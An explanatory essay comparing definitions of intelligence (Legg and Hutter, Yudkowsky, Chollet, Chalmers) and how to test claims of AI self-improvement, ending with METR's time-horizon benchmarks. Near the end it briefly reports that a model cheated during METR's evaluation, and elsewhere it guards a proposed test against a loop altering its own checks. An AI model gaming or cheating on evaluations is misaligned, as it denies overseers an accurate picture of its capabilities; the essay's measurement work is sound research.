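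Learning counts too, but only through its effect on reward. An agent that learns quickly starts collecting reward sooner, but one that already knows what to do starts sooner still, and its score doesn't depend on whether the knowledge came from its own experience or from its programmers. A huge lookup table of the right actions would score just as well. Leike and Hutter note that an agent can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by memorising what AIXI would do over a long enough initial period.

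The measure does penalise narrowness. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would score very low because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter reckon that a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked would score higher. AlphaZero's separate networks for chess, shogi and Go would each have the same problem as Deep Blue.

Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't include computation. They considered adding limits on resources and decided that this would be "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. They regard intelligence per unit of computation as an important goal for AI research, but a separate quantity from intelligence.

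Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, object that the formula treats the agent as separate from the physical world, so that its thinking has no physical limits and uses no physical resources. This matters for a self-improvement loop because every round uses computation that could have gone into something else.

### Optimization power

Yudkowsky's alternative, in the 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power*, is to measure how small a target a system hits. Rank all the possible outcomes by how well they serve the system's goal. Then count how many are at least as good as the one the system achieved. If there are $M$ equally likely outcomes and $N$ of them are that good, the optimization power is

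$$\log_2 \frac{M}{N} \text{ bits}$$

If only 4 of 1,024 possible outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved, that result represents 8 bits of optimisation power. *How to measure optimisation power* calculates that a one-in-a-million result is worth 19.9 bits, then asks what exactly "a million random tries" means.

Outcomes are rarely equally likely, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* includes a default distribution, which describes what we would expect to happen if the system did nothing or took some standard action. The measured optimisation can depend heavily on this default. Suppose a coding agent writes a program that passes all its tests. If the default is random characters, that could count as hundreds of bits of optimisation. If the default is the previous version of the agent, which passes one time in four, it counts as 2 bits. Choosing a default involves the same sort of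 freedom as choosing a reference machine, but the assumptions are easier to see.

Bits of optimization also don't measure how much computation the system needed. The loop that searches for a secret 100-bit string achieves 100 bits of optimization when it finds the string, whether the scoring made the search quick or nearly endless.

A reader of Yudkowsky's follow-up essay, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, raised a more awkward case. Suppose one program has to output 10 million identical bits, and another has to output 10 million bits that make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Only two strings meet the first condition, all 0s and all 1s, so the first program achieves 9,999,999 bits of optimization. Far more strings make pleasant songs, so the second program gets fewer bits for what looks like a much more impressive feat. Yudkowsky replied that the first task only seems easy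 because people think of a short program that does it. For a blind search with a pass-or-fail test, it would be the harder problem. This justifies the scores, but it also means that raw bits don't measure what most people mean by intelligence.

Like Legg and Hutter's measure, optimization power measures how well a system attains a goal. An observer has to know the goal before counting bits, because otherwise any 30 coin flips could be a 30-bit success for someone who wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky proposes crediting a system with a goal only if doing so makes its behaviour simpler to predict. This rule helps an observer identify the system's goal, but it doesn't test whether the system can discover a goal for itself.

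### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky called intelligence "efficient cross-domain optimization", so besides having optimization power, a system has to work in many areas and use its resources well. He first suggested dividing the bits of optimization power by the resources used, but later conceded that this was "handwaving". In his example, one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratio is the same, but he thinks the second mind is probably much better designed.

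Comparing both minds with random guessing shows why. A 40-bit result takes about $2^{40}$ guesses, or 1.1 trillion. If each guess took one operation, the first mind would do no better than chance. An 80-bit result takes about $10^{24}$ guesses, so the second mind would do about 600 billion times better than chance. Bits are logarithmic, so doubling the number of bits squares the number of guesses needed.

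The economist Robin Hanson proposed using a production function instead, which gives a system's output for every combination of inputs. Yudkowsky objected that someone would still have to put a value on inputs and outputs as different as memory, time and a new idea. He would accept ranking systems by what they achieve with the same resources, even if some pairs couldn't be ranked. This gives up on measuring intelligence with a single number, but it is the version of the idea that experimenters can use.

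### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

The other tradition defines intelligence as the ability to learn. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow called it "the capacity to acquire capacity", a phrase that *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) praises for shifting attention from the results of training to the process. Legg and Hutter illustrate why the choice of definition matters by asking whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The adult can do far more, but the child may learn something new faster.

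Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, turned this idea into a formula. He argues that skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence, because developers can "buy" as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. AlphaZero, for example, reached its strength at chess by playing far more games than anyone could fit into a lifetime. Leaving out some detail, his definition is

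$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

The average runs over a chosen set of tasks $T$. For each task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it and $\omega_T$ is the value placed on doing so. $C$ stands for a course of training that gets the system to that level, and $p_C$ for its probability, so a learner that succeeds only some of the time scores lower. The quantities in the fraction all come from comparing information with the length of the shortest program that solves the task:

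- *Priors*, $P_T$, are the share of that solution already present in the system before training.
- *Experience*, $E_{T,C}$, is the relevant new information that the system receives during training. A slow learner that needs the same lesson several times accumulates more of it.
- *Generalization difficulty*, $GD_{T,C}$, is the share of the solution that the system can't get from its starting state or from the simplest program that was perfect in training. It is zero if doing what worked in training is enough for the test.

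Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. One needs experience of 0.3 and the other needs 1.1. Dividing generalization difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$ for the quick learner and $0.6/1.2 = 0.5$ for the slow one. The task therefore contributes three times as much to the quick learner's score, although both systems are now equally skilled at it.

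The definition covers acquiring goals in the third sense, which is gaining new abilities. It doesn't treat goal discovery separately, because Chollet assumes that the system is trying to produce good solutions and doesn't model why.

Oddly, a perfect expert can score close to zero under this definition, because a system that can already do a task before training has nothing left to generalise. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026), which proposes a similar measure based on energy, handles this sensibly by treating efficiency of acquisition as a flow, like income, and useful structure already acquired as a stock, like wealth. A deployed system that has stopped learning has an efficiency of zero at that moment, but it can still be intelligent.

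Chollet's formula has the same practical problem as Legg and Hutter's, since no program can compute the length of the shortest solution. But it is less sensitive to the choice of reference machine. If translating between machines adds 100 bits to a solution that is 100,000 bits long, the fraction hardly changes. The choice of tasks matters more, and Chollet openly ties his measure to tasks that people value.

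*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but not as the whole of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the ARC-AGI tests associated with Chollet's definition might measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Chollet himself claims that his definition is useful, not that it is the only correct one.

His measure doesn't include computation, although people often assume it does. He mentions computation, time, energy and risk as things that others could add. *A Matter of Time* (2026) does something like this for living things, dividing the gain in competence by the combined data, energy, development and time it required. Adding those up requires a common unit, which brings back Yudkowsky's problem of valuing different resources. From here on, "skill-acquisition efficiency" means the amount of new skill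 a system gains per unit of experience, prior knowledge and computation, so that heavy use of any of the three counts against it. It is best to report the three separately.

### A successor that is better and costs more

Suppose a self-improvement loop produces a successor that solves 80 of 100 tasks, where its predecessor solved 50. The successor also uses 100 times as much computation.

Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the successor is more intelligent regardless of the extra computation it uses, provided its gains on these tasks outweigh any losses in other environments.

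The successor also has more optimization power. If a random attempt at a task succeeds one time in a thousand, the chance of solving at least 50 out of 100 tasks by luck corresponds to about 402 bits for the old system, and the chance of solving at least 80 corresponds to about 728 bits for the successor. Per operation, however, the successor has only about one fifty-fifth as many bits as the old system. Yudkowsky's own example shows that this ratio is of little use.

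His fallback of comparing systems at equal resources is more informative, because it distinguishes two cases with identical headline figures. It means giving the old system 100 times the computation as well. In the first case, the old system has an even chance on every attempt at every task. If a reliable test can recognise a correct answer, six attempts are enough to solve 98% of the tasks. The loop has then only produced a system that tries more often, and the old system could have beaten the new one with a fraction of that computation. In the second case, the old system always solves the same 50 tasks and always fails the rest. Extra attempts then gain nothing, and the new system can do things that the old one couldn't do with any amount of computation.

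The successor should also be tested at the old computation budget. It might solve only 30% of the tasks, which would make the old system better when computation is scarce and the new one better when it is plentiful. Hanson's production function can describe this situation properly, unlike any single score.

Under Chollet's definition, we can't tell which system is more intelligent without knowing how much each knew beforehand. A simplified version of his formula multiplies skill by generalization difficulty and divides the result by the sum of priors and experience. If the difficulty is 0.6 and priors and experience add up to 0.5 for both systems, the old one scores 0.60 and the successor 0.96. But if extra training on similar tasks raised the successor's total to 1.0, it would score at most 0.48 and count as less intelligent than the old system. If the formula also includes computation,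 the result depends on whether the hundredfold increase was used once, to learn the skill, or is needed for every task.

### What a loop has to change

Under Legg and Hutter's definition, anything that raises reward across enough environments counts as progress for a self-improvement loop, including better weights, a better harness, a longer search or a bigger table of memorised answers. This definition makes it close to a tautology that high scores on a rich set of targets amount to intelligence, but leaves open which targets belong in the set. Optimization power sets a similar requirement, but measures gains against a default that has to stay fixed. If each generation's default is its own predecessor, a system could gain 2 bits every round while the real improvements shrink towards nothing. To show an increase in intelligence in Yudkowsky's full sense, the loop's successors would also have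 to do better in several different areas with equal resources.

Chollet's definition is much more demanding because it requires a different part of the loop to improve. In his terms, a training algorithm that produces game-playing networks is the intelligent system, and each finished network is a "skill program", a product of intelligence. AlphaZero's loop produced better and better networks while its learning method stayed the same, so it gained skill but not intelligence. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, Chollet would require improvement in $I$, the improver, while Legg and Hutter would accept improvement in $X$, the thing being modified. This distinction is harder to apply to language models, which can learn a new task from a few examples in their input even when their weights are frozen. A change to a harness could make that kind of learning more efficient, but a higher coding score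 doesn't show that it has.

A system that is good enough at the tasks involved in AI research could help build a better successor, even if it needed a huge amount of training data to learn them. The case for recursive self-improvement therefore doesn't depend on meeting Chollet's definition of intelligence. The most relevant measure to start with is how well a system achieves goals in AI research on a stated budget. The budget matters because if a successor needed a hundred times as many chips to run, a laboratory with a fixed supply could run only one copy for every hundred of the system it replaced.

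Skill-acquisition efficiency becomes important when the research reaches problems that nobody has training data for. A loop that needs thousands of solved examples to improve would slow down on these problems, while one that can learn from a handful could keep improving. The two quantities can also reach human level at different times, so forecasters have to specify which one they are predicting.

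## The objection that intelligence is too vague to test

The same successor can count as more intelligent under Legg and Hutter's definition and less intelligent under Chollet's, so a sceptic may reasonably ask whether anyone could test the claim that AI systems will make themselves more intelligent. Disagreement over a definition doesn't settle that question. In MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser is glad that nobody waited for a precise definition of self-driving cars before discussing them seriously. But he adds that a term is useless if it carries no information. Critics give four reasons to think that claims about self-improving intelligence carry very little: people can read a goal into anything that happens, intelligence may have many dimensions and no overall scale, the units are arbitrary, and it is often unclear what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to.

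### Reading goals into outcomes

If intelligence is the ability to attain goals, and an observer infers a system's goals from what it brings about, then every system attains its goals perfectly. Even a rock that rolls down a hill would count as attaining the goal of reaching the bottom. No test could then disprove the claim that a loop increases intelligence, because whatever the loop produced would count as its goal.

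Matuschak's notes on Rich Sutton's *The Definition of Intelligence* cover a similar puzzle about whether a thermostat has a goal. Sutton, a computer scientist, says a system has a goal when treating it as if it has one helps an observer understand its behaviour. This seems to make the circularity worse, since two observers could find different goals in the same system.

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* addresses this problem by inferring the goal from some of the evidence and testing it on the rest. For example, a program might move around a grid of 16 squares and end its first few trials on the blue one. An observer guesses that blue is the goal and predicts that the next ten trials will end there too, even though the obstacles are moved each time. If they do, the result is 40 bits of evidence, because random movement would end on blue in all ten trials only about once in a trillion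 tries (1 in $16^{10}$). Stating the goal took only 4 bits, enough to pick one square out of 16. Someone who waits until the end and says the goal was whichever ten squares the program landed on needs 40 bits to list them, which cancels out the evidence.

Moving the obstacles matters because talk of goals becomes useful when we can predict the destination but not the route. Yudkowsky points out that if a coin always comes up heads, saying it "wants" to come up heads predicts no better than saying it always does.

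Self-improvement loops are an easier case, because somebody has to write down the target before the loop can run. The circularity comes back if people choose their evidence afterwards. Suppose a successor is no better than its predecessor and takes 20 unrelated tests, each with a 5% chance of showing a false improvement. There is a 64% chance that at least one test will show an improvement. Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by deciding, once a computer can do a task, that the task never required intelligence. Both sides can avoid these mistakes by choosing the tests in advance.

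Robin Hanson objected in a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* that wealth and power also help people achieve unlikely goals. A company that doubles its supply of chips may achieve more without any of its systems becoming more capable, so a fair test needs a fixed budget as well as a fixed goal.

### Intelligence without a single scale

The best-known attack on the idea of a single scale of intelligence is *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly on his blog, The Technium. Kelly considers how to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, and says no scientific evidence supports any such order. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do, but its mind is weaker in other ways. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

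Kelly is probably right about the animals, but his conclusion doesn't follow. A system that is better than another at everything is ahead however the abilities are weighted. Good's ultraintelligent machine fits this description, because he defined it as surpassing people in *all* intellectual activities. Kelly doubts that one machine could do this, because engineering involves trade-offs and no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. But that is a prediction about machines that could turn out to be wrong, so the comparison must be meaningful. Such trade-offs also matter less for a self-improvement loop, because a company could use one system to write code and another to choose experiments. Kelly's own list of possible minds includes one that can create a greater mind, which can in turn create a greater one.

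The more serious difficulty is that clear comparisons might be rare. If two systems' results on ten abilities were unrelated, one system would do better on all ten in only 1 of every 512 pairs. In the other 511, which system counted as more intelligent would depend on how much weight each ability gets. How often comparisons are clear therefore depends on whether systems that are better at one ability tend to be better at the others.

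Scott Alexander (2023), in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, argues that different mental abilities are correlated, and that this is enough to make intelligence a useful concept. He compares it to strength. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother on any sensible test, but whether he is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may depend on the test. The word "strength" is still useful, and would become worthless only if arm strength, grip strength and winning fights were unrelated. Alexander reports a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and maths scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test. If the scores follow a bell curve, this means that when two test-takers are picked at random, the one with the higher maths score also has the higher verbal score about 76% of the time. The correlation he reports between the grip strengths of a person's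 two hands is similar, at 0.76.

Abilities that correlate in people might not correlate in machines. *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, attributes much of the correlation in people to their brains sharing roughly the same architecture, while AI systems can have very different ones. GPT-4 would probably have done very well in a written exam about football and scored zero in a practical one. A trained monkey might do the reverse. The reply concludes that there is no good answer to whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car.

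One commenter there suspects that the amount of computation plays the same role in AI models as general intelligence does in people, so that bigger models get better at many things at once. The commenter also thinks that the argument for an intelligence explosion is only slightly weaker if intelligence is a bundle of capacities rather than a single scale. This seems right if the bundle includes everything that AI research needs.

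Even when abilities are correlated, selecting hard for one raises the others by less. Alexander mentions that Garry Kasparov, the former chess champion, scored 135 on an IQ test, about 2.3 standard deviations above average. If his chess ability was one in a billion, it was about 6 standard deviations above average. He is only one person, but selecting AI agents by their coding scores should likewise produce smaller gains in abilities the scores don't cover.

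### Chalmers's version without the word "intelligence"

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) avoids defining intelligence by replacing it with two capacities. $G$ is a capacity that helps a system build other systems with more $G$, and his example is programming ability. $H$ is a capacity people care about, such as skill at a particular kind of reasoning.

Let $G(x)$ be a system's level of the first capacity, and $G'(x)$ the highest level it could give to a system it builds. Chalmers needs people to be able to build something with more $G$ than they have. He also needs better systems to be proportionately better builders, so that if $a$ has more $G$ than $b$, then

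$$\frac{G'(a)}{G'(b)} \geq \frac{G(a)}{G(b)}$$

If the first machine is 10% better than its makers, it can then build one at least 10% better than itself, and so on. After $n$ generations, the machines' level is at least $1.1^n$ times the human level, which is more than 100 times by the 49th generation. This assumes that nothing stops the machines from using their abilities, such as a disaster, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build successors.

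For $H$, Chalmers requires only that a large enough increase in $G$ can always produce some increase in $H$. This condition can hold even if $H$ rises slowly and steadily while $G$ explodes. Suppose that $H$ rises by one point whenever $G$ grows tenfold. If $G$ grows by 10% per generation, each point takes about 24 generations. Someone who cares about medical research, for example, therefore needs to know how strongly it depends on programming ability, as well as whether it does.

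The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be centred on humans. Chalmers answers in *The Singularity: A Reply* that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in what it measures would still be enormously significant.

The argument doesn't need an agreed definition of intelligence, but the inequality must still be true of some real capacity. Chalmers's evidence is that Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet he could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, before the easy ideas had run out. He also doubts that the difference was small, or that Turing's machines could design anything themselves. These are good objections,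 and the example supports very little.

Chalmers also recounts a parody that a teacher suggested to him at Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, probably because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. The argument has the same form for any capacity, so its form can't make it convincing. Researchers have to measure how much of a gain carries over to the next generation, and they can do this for programming ability.

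### The same progress in different units

Suppose a chess program gains 100 Elo points a year while its opponent stays the same. Leaving out draws, its record looks like this:

| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 6 | 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The Elo lead grows linearly, the odds of winning grow exponentially, and the chance of winning levels off. Ord explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, a more basic quantity defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. It isn't clear which of these quantities, if any, is the true measure of progress.

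This weakens arguments on both sides. Thorstad counts linear Elo gains as evidence against an intelligence explosion and invites his opponents to supply a measure that shows exponential improvement. The odds of winning are such a measure, but they give his opponents little support, because a change of units can turn any straight line into an exponential. Kelly says there is no evidence of exponential growth in intelligence "no matter how you measure it", which overlooks the odds in chess. He also says that nobody has a metric for intelligence, which seems to leave him no way to know how fast it is growing.

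Thorstad's other demand is harder to meet. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million. Thorstad asks anyone who thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent to explain what kind of intelligence this is, and why increasing it would proportionally increase the ability to design AI. A scale is worth using if it predicts something else. For example, there would be good reason to measure progress in odds if doubling a system's odds of solving a problem reliably halved the time needed to build the next system.

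Whether Chalmers's inequality holds also depends on the scale used to measure $G$, as he acknowledges. If $G$ goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000 to 10,000, it grows tenfold in every generation. If the same machines are scored by the logarithm of $G$, they go from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, and the proportional gain shrinks from 100% to 50% to 33%. Chalmers restricts the argument to measures that fit people's intuitive sense of intelligence, which reintroduces some of the vagueness.

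### Conclusions that survive a change of scale

Ord works out which conclusions depend on the scale. He calls two measures "similar" if each grows without limit whenever the other does. A quantity and its logarithm are similar, so if one reaches infinity by a certain date, the other does too. For example, if $A = 1/(10-t)$, where $t$ is in years, then $A$ is 1 after 9 years, 10 after 9.9 years and 100 after 9.99 years, while its base-10 logarithm is 0, 1 and 2. The logarithm grows far more slowly, but both go to infinity at year 10.

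A claim that capability is growing faster than exponentially is incomplete without a scale for measuring capability. Suppose capability after $t$ years is $A = 2^{t^2}$. Its values after one, two, three and four years are 2, 16, 512 and 65,536, and it eventually overtakes every exponential. If we instead measure capability by the base-2 logarithm of $A$, the values are 1, 4, 9 and 16, which is slower than exponential growth.

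The remaining conclusion is about a literal singularity, which hardly anyone expects, so comparisons of time are more useful. Ord imagines AI assistance speeding up research tenfold, so that each year brings a decade of the progress people would have made alone. If that is true in Elo points, it is also true in odds and percentages, because changing the units changes the number assigned to each level but not when anyone reaches it.

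Nobody can observe the path without AI assistance, so forecasters extrapolate it from earlier years, and the result again depends on the scale. For example, if a score rises from 1 to 2 to 4 over two years and then jumps to 16 in the third, the third year contains two doublings, which is two years' worth of progress at the earlier pace of one doubling a year. Counted in points, the gain that year is 12, which is six years' worth at the previous year's pace of 2 points a year.

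Ord also gives an example where one measure goes to infinity and nothing dramatic happens. Engineers often rate a system by its mean time between failures. Suppose an AI system does tasks that take an hour each, and its error rate starts at 10% and falls by one percentage point a month. Its mean time between failures is 10 hours at first, 20 hours after five months, 100 hours after nine months and 1,000 hours after 9.9 months. At ten months it is infinite, though the system's reliability has risen in a straight line from 90% to 100%.

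These two measures aren't similar in Ord's sense, because reliability can't go above 100%. He compares the infinity to one that appeared at the event horizon in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole. Physicists took decades to establish that this second infinity came from the choice of coordinates.

The example is relevant to the time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Ord says that time horizons have grown exponentially in recent years, or perhaps faster, and that they behave somewhat like a mean time between failures. A system with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of computer work in the test perfectly, however long the job, but it might still be poor at learning from experience or coming up with original ideas. A steep rise in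 time horizons is therefore weak evidence of an explosion in anything the test doesn't cover.

### What counts as the "self"

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is supposed to be. Something has to generate the signal that distinguishes better changes from worse ones, and something has to change that signal when it stops being useful. Salvaggio credits many recent gains to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as coding problems. He accepts that the gains are real but doesn't think they imply progress on the other abilities that self-improvement requires.

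He cites a study from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The human researchers graded the agents' work. The agents could do the engineering, but they didn't respond to feedback and kept following approaches that had clearly failed. At a company that relied on such agents, AI would write the code, but people would still choose what to try, and it is unclear whether that should count as AI improving itself.

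Researchers can answer this objection by drawing a boundary around what the loop is allowed to change, holding everything else fixed, and testing whether progress continues. The result can depend on where they draw the boundary. If the "self" includes an AI company's staff, the company was already improving itself before it had any useful AI. If the "self" is only a model and its harness, progress may stop once the model has learned everything that the existing tests reward. Neither boundary is the correct one, but each gives a prediction that an experiment could disprove. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiment left the model that proposed the changes outside the boundary, so it couldn't show whether the proposals would get better.

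Salvaggio also makes a bolder claim, that a closed loop behaves like a microphone next to its own speaker. Agents that are copies of one model will converge on the same tasks, and the result will be noise. This could be tested by, for example, counting how many different approaches the agents try in each round. The claim isn't true of every closed loop, since AlphaGo Zero's was closed and still worked. But the rules of Go determined exactly who had won, and the quality of the feedback probably matters more than whether the loop is closed.

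### What a testable claim has to state

"This loop will make the coding agent more intelligent" is compatible with almost any result. To make a claim that could fail, its author has to name a measure, a scale, a resource budget, an evaluator and a result that would refute it. For an agent that starts out solving half of its test tasks, the claim might be:

> The loop will raise the agent's odds of solving a task by at least 20% per round over five rounds, with 1,000 hours of chip time per round and the model's weights frozen. The test is 400 programming tasks that the loop never uses, with the same limit on computation per task before and after the loop runs. People outside the loop write the checks that mark the answers, and the loop can't alter those checks.

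Five increases of 20% multiply the odds by about 2.5, which would raise the success rate from 50% to 71%. With 400 tasks, luck typically moves the score by two or three percentage points, so a final score of 66% or less would be good evidence that the claim is false. If the claim were about the percentage of solved tasks instead of the odds, a 20% increase per round would require the agent to solve more than 100% of the tasks by the fourth round.

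Experiments of this kind can't confirm or rule out that a loop is heading for a singularity without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. As Ord shows, that depends on the entire future path, and experiments measure only a limited range. A testable claim therefore has to cover a stated range, such as the next five rounds or the next tenfold improvement. Sceptics who say that AI can't really improve itself should be just as specific about which gain, on which test and with what budget, would change their minds.

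## Measuring progress toward a fixed goal

The most direct way to test whether AI systems are becoming more capable is to give each new system the same goal and record how far it gets. Most of the decisions come before any system runs:

1. The testers write the goal down as a set of tasks, with enough of them that luck doesn't decide the result. Some should be too hard for today's systems, because a test that they already pass can't register later improvement.
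2. Skilled people attempt the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. A rise from 40% to 50% is progress, but without human results nobody can tell how much work the extra tasks represent.
3. Every system gets a stated budget of money, computation or time. The budget has to cover everything a system uses, including any experiments it runs, or an expensive system could look cheap.
4. The testers choose a judge. A program is cheap and consistent but checks only what its author thought of. An expert notices more, but costs more, and two experts may disagree.
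5. Each system attempts every task several times, because the same agent can pass on one run and fail on the next. The testers choose its harness using separate practice tasks, so that they don't tune it to the real ones.
6. They plot success against the resources spent, with one curve for each system.

A newer system with a higher curve is better at the goal, but the curve doesn't show whether AI, people or extra chips produced the gain.

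### How spending changes the comparison

Most published results leave out the curve and give one score at one budget. METR (2026), a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI agents, surveys the alternatives in *Metrics of Agent Ability*. Suppose two agents and a human professional get these scores on a programming problem:

| Spending | Old agent | New agent | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
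| $10 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| $100 | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| $1,000 | 50 | 65 | 45 |
| $10,000 | 50 | 75 | 85 |

The old agent scores higher at $10, the two tie at $100, and the new agent is 15 points ahead at $1,000. Both agents reach 45 points for the same $100, a tenth of the professional's price. At the prices in the table, only the new agent reaches 65 points.

One measure in METR's survey is the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person with the same money. Interpolating between the rows on a logarithmic scale gives about $1,300 for the old agent and $4,600 for the new one. This measure suits tasks where agents do better on small budgets and people do better on large ones, which METR thinks is true of most tasks today. Once agents do better at every budget, there is no horizon to measure, but the ratio of costs at a fixed score can still be used.

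A single score is good enough if it stops rising at a modest budget, but some scores keep climbing. According to METR's survey, the success rate of AlphaCode, an older programming system, rose from nearly 0% to over 15% with 1,000 retries and to over 30% with a million. Anyone comparing a new system with AlphaCode could decide the winner by choosing the number of retries. Testers sometimes limit the budget to keep a test difficult enough. In one test, AISI capped agents at 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) because without the cap they succeeded too often for anyone to calculate how long a task they could manage.

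Spending doesn't explain all recent progress, though. METR cites a study by McFadyen and colleagues, which found that newer models improved mainly by solving tasks more reliably and solving more of them, rather than by getting the same results more cheaply.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

A score of 65 has no meaning outside its own test. METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because it is measured in hours of human work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours. An agent then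 attempts each task six times.

METR fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis of METR's data, write it as

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

where $p(t)$ is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person $t$ minutes. The left side is the logarithm of the agent's odds. A more capable agent has a higher $\alpha$, and $\beta$ is the amount by which the log odds fall each time the task gets twice as long. Suppose the best fit for some agent is $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = 0.5$:

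| Human time | Log odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 3 | 95% |
| 16 minutes | 2 | 88% |
| 64 minutes | 1 | 73% |
| 256 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 1,024 minutes | −1 | 27% |

The agent's 50% time horizon is 256 minutes, or a little over four hours. For the 80% horizon, the odds of success must be 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. That gives $\log_2 t = (4 - 1.39)/0.5 \approx 5.2$, so $t$ is about 37 minutes. Extending the same curve to 99% gives 26 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

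A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The agent's success rate on tasks of that length averages about 50%, but it varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only with the mixed third.

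### Results up to the limit of the test

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file, as it stood in October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals for the 50% horizon:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
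| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the best models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. On the newer set of tasks, METR puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days (confidence interval 104 to 158), or about sevenfold growth a year.

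The growth from one model to the next is much less certain than the overall trend. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.4 but the 80% horizon by a factor of only 1.4. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, an early-2026 post about the trend, suspected that noise had inflated the 50% figure. Nguyen and Fithian's results support this suspicion. They found that using the same $\beta$ for every AI predicts results on held-out tasks better than fitting a separate $\beta$ for each. With a shared $\beta$, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so the two must grow at the same rate.

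Mythos Preview reached the limit of what this method can measure. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR treats any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. To find where an agent's chance of success drops to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of that point. Once an agent passes most of the longest tasks, the data would look much the same whether its horizon was 20 hours or 50. This problem, called saturation, affects every fixed test that systems keep getting better at. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. By June, METR couldn't give a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because the model cheated and the estimate ran from 11 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR counted the cheating.

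The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but timing people on them takes a lot of work. Two human attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work. When METR (2026) released the current set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the others.

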